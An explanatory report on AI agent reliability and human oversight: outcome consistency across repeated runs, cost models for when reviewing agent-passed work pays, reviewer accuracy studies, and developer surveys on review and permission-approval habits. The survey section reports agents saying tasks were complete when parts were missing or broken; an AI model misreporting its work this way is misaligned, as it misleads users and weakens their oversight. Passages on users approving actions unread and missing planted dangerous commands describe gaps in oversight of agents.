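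### The same task, run again

A user who has seen an agent complete a task may expect it to succeed again. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* tested this with 15 models, the newest from mid-2026, by running every task five times. If an agent succeeds in a share *p*ₜ of its runs on task *t*, its outcome consistency over *T* tasks is

$$C=\frac{1}{T}\sum_t (2p_t-1)^2$$

A task scores 1 if all five runs succeed or all five fail, 0.36 if four succeed, and 0.04 if three do. Even if a coin toss decided every run, the expected score would be 0.2, because five tosses often split more unevenly than three to two.

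Consistency was low for all the models, even with deliberate randomness turned off wherever possible. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a task. Consistency matters to users because an agent that always fails the same 40% of tasks is easier to work with than one that fails a different 40% each time. Users can learn which tasks not to give the first agent.

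*DMAIC-Bench* (2026) shows that both patterns can occur together. GLM-5.3-Flash attempted each of 48 analytical tasks three times. It was right at least once on 26 tasks (54%), including 15 (31%) where it was right all three times, and never right on the other 22. If all the tasks had been equally hard for it, an agent that solved 54% of them at least once would have solved only about 1% all three times. Most of the variation therefore came from differences between tasks, but the agent still failed at least once on 11 of the 26 tasks it could solve.

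Whether an agent finishes a task at all can vary from run to run. Wiedmann and colleagues tested agents on scientific tasks, running each set-up five times. A set-up combined a model with particular instructions and a time limit of 5 to 20 minutes. In 42% of the set-ups, the agent submitted an answer in some runs but not in others. Among runs that made a genuine attempt, differences between set-ups explained only 46% of the variation in scores, and the rest arose between runs of the same set-up. The researchers concluded that a fair comparison needs about five runs per set-up. The short time limits probably made unfinished runs more common than they would be in ordinary use.

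### When to review work that the agent has passed

A person can't review everything an agent does, and a passed self-check doesn't settle whether a review is worthwhile. That also depends on what a mistake would cost. If *q* is the probability that the passed work is wrong, *L* the loss from using wrong work and *C* the cost of a review that always finds and fixes the error, a review pays when

$$qL > C$$

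Suppose a mistake would cost $100 and a review would cost $20. At the average pass reliability of 52% that Luo and colleagues measured, the expected loss from skipping the review is 0.48 × $100 = $48, so the person should review the work. At a pass reliability of 90%, the expected loss is $10, and the review costs more than it saves. The expected loss equals the cost of the review at 80%. If a mistake would cost $1,000, even work with a pass reliability of 90% is worth reviewing.

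People who review an agent's work miss errors and sometimes reject correct work. In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) had 14 people check a web agent's answers to eight questions. Four of the answers were wrong. In one case, the agent had looked for the cheapest student apartment in the wrong city. Participants had five minutes per question and could search the web themselves. An ordinary interface gave them the answer, links to sources and a log of the agent's steps. A second interface also showed the pages the agent had relied on, with the agent's searches and filters still in place.

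| | Ordinary interface | Interface with evidence pages |
|---|---|---|
| Agent wrong, person submits the right answer | 61% | 68% |
| Agent right, person submits the right answer | 89% | 96% |
| Average time when the person was right | 168 seconds | 130 seconds |

The evidence pages saved time, but the differences in accuracy were not statistically significant. Participants rated their confidence at 6.05 out of 7 with the evidence pages, compared with 4.82.

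To allow for such mistakes, let *f* be the share of wrong results that a reviewer corrects and *g* the share of right results that a reviewer spoils. A review then pays when

$$fqL-g(1-q)L > C$$

With the ordinary interface, *f* is about 0.61 and *g* about 0.11. At the same loss and cost as before, a review is worthwhile only if pass reliability is below 57%, down from 80%. With the evidence pages, the limit is 67%. These limits are rough because each percentage in the table's first two rows comes from only 28 trials. Zhang and colleagues watched the participants and told them to submit correct answers, so people may well be less careful in everyday use.

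A review that often fails is therefore worth less than the simple rule suggests, but that doesn't make unreviewed work safer. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* notes that an agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks may be useful as an assistant when someone checks its output, but unacceptable when its output takes effect directly.

### Reviewing only the work the agent doubts

It takes less work to accept the outputs in which the agent is most confident and review only the rest. This doesn't require calibrated probabilities, since only the order matters, but the agent's confidence must usually be higher for correct work than for incorrect work. AUROC, which measures this, was between 0.51 and 0.64 for the judges that read finished patches, where 0.5 is chance.

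The table shows what such values mean when 48% of the passed work is wrong. It assumes that confidence in right work and confidence in wrong work follow bell curves of equal width, which are further apart when AUROC is higher.

| Share of work accepted, most confident first | Wrong among accepted work, AUROC 0.55 | Wrong among accepted work, AUROC 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 48% | 48% |
| 75% | 46% | 33% |
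| 50% | 44% | 16% |
| 25% | 42% | 5% |
| 10% | 40% | 2% |

At an AUROC of 0.55, a person who reviews all but the tenth of the work the agent is most confident about still accepts errors in 40% of that tenth. If an accepted error costs 100 and a perfect review costs 20, an item is worth reviewing when its chance of being wrong is above 20%. At 0.55, that is practically every item, so the agent's confidence saves almost no reviewing. At 0.90, the person could skip the review for about a third of the work. They couldn't skip it for the whole most confident half, because that half is wrong only 16% of the time on average, but its least confident items are wrong more than 20% of the time.

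Whether newer models make this plan more practical depends on the task. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* reports that calibration improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination generally improved on the customer-service tasks of τ-bench, but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones.

### How people review agents' work

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of these, 52% said they carefully review most or all of the code that agents write, but 69% agreed that line-by-line review can't keep up with it. The survey also found that 41% often saw agents say a task was complete when parts were missing or broken, and just over half found it hard to spot problems in code that looks plausible.

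*A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) cites a practitioner whose weekly output rose from a few hundred lines of code to between 10,000 and 20,000 after coding agents arrived. If that person once spent an hour a week on review, reviewing the new output just as carefully would take several working days.

Developers save time by reviewing test results, plans or summaries instead of the code. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced users of coding agents, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. Many treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. One told the agent to run the tests and show the results, because they were easier to review than the code. Others approved a plan and assumed the agent would follow it, or skimmed its summary of the changes. Several recognised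 that relying on tests works only if the tests are good, and one argued that people should take full responsibility for the test cases.

If the agent wrote the tests, a developer who reads only the results is relying on the agent's own check. Another participant gave the same prompt to two different agents and trusted the result more if they agreed. This is probably better than using one agent, but both could make the same mistake.

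Developers are even less careful about the actions agents take while working, such as running commands or opening files that contain passwords. In the survey, 64% often approved at least one kind of action without close review. The figure was not significantly lower, at 61%, among those who reviewed code carefully. Developers who gave agents more freedom also tended to approve more actions without close review. Knowing the risks didn't seem to help, since 70% of those aware of a security or privacy problem involving agents often approved actions this way, compared with 43% of those who reported none. Wu and colleagues relied on self-reports from a sample that was not representative.

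Usage records also suggest that approval becomes a habit. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which argues for replacing most permission requests with an automatic check, reports that users approve 97% of such requests but reject 39% of plans. It also reports that 1,053 paid testers caught only 13.6% of planted dangerous commands. But people don't necessarily stop paying attention. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes an earlier Anthropic study in which experienced users more often let the agent proceed without approval, but also interrupted it more often when something seemed unusual.

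Supervising agents takes effort even when they save work. In the survey, 83% of developers said that agents reduced their workload, but 63% found at least five of ten supervision activities very or extremely demanding. Reviewing an agent's work is therefore tiring as well as time-consuming.

### What changes when first attempts improve

This looks less worrying if agents make fewer mistakes in the first place. A passed check multiplies the odds that the work is right by about 2.3, so the odds after a pass depend heavily on the odds before the check. The table keeps the check the same and changes only the quality of the work.

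| Right before the check | Right after a pass | Expected loss without review, if a mistake costs 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 32% | 52% | 48 |
| 63% | 80% | 20 |
| 80% | 90% | 10 |
| 95% | 98% | 2 |
| 99% | 99.6% | 0.4 |

When an agent's first attempts are right 63% of the time, a perfect review that costs 20 only just breaks even. At 95%, there is little reason to review ordinary work even if the agent's check is mediocre. With the lowest factor of the ten models, 1.8, the probability that the work is right after passing the check would still be 97%.

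Long tasks benefit even more. If the accuracy of each step rises from 95% to 99%, all 20 steps are right in 82% of runs without any checks, which is better than perfect repair or perfect detection achieved at 95%. Sinha and colleagues express this as the number of steps *H* after which the chance of a flawless run falls to one half:

$$H=\frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p}$$

If every step is equally likely to be right and errors are independent, an agent has a 50% chance of completing about 14 steps without a mistake at 95% accuracy per step, 69 at 99% and 693 at 99.9%. When allowed to reason before answering, GPT-5 added up 2,176 numbers in one turn with at least 80% accuracy, which in this simple model corresponds to about one error in 10,000 steps. Agents' real work contains much harder steps, but the result shows how much longer a task agents can complete when accuracy per step improves slightly.

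People also give better agents harder work. Using the prices of similar freelance jobs, Anthropic estimated that the value of Claude Code tasks rose by about 27% on average between October 2025 and April 2026. If difficulty rises with value, the share of first attempts that succeed may grow more slowly in practice than on a fixed benchmark. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* makes a related point in response to the claim that capable models will become reliable anyway. A model that never fails is consistent by definition, but researchers keep moving to harder tasks that current models fail.

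The success rate for the work at hand is therefore the one that matters. Agents succeed on nearly 100% of the repaired SWE-Bench Pro tasks, where a pass adds almost nothing to what a user already knows, but their success rate is zero by the standard Epoch AI sets for its own staff.
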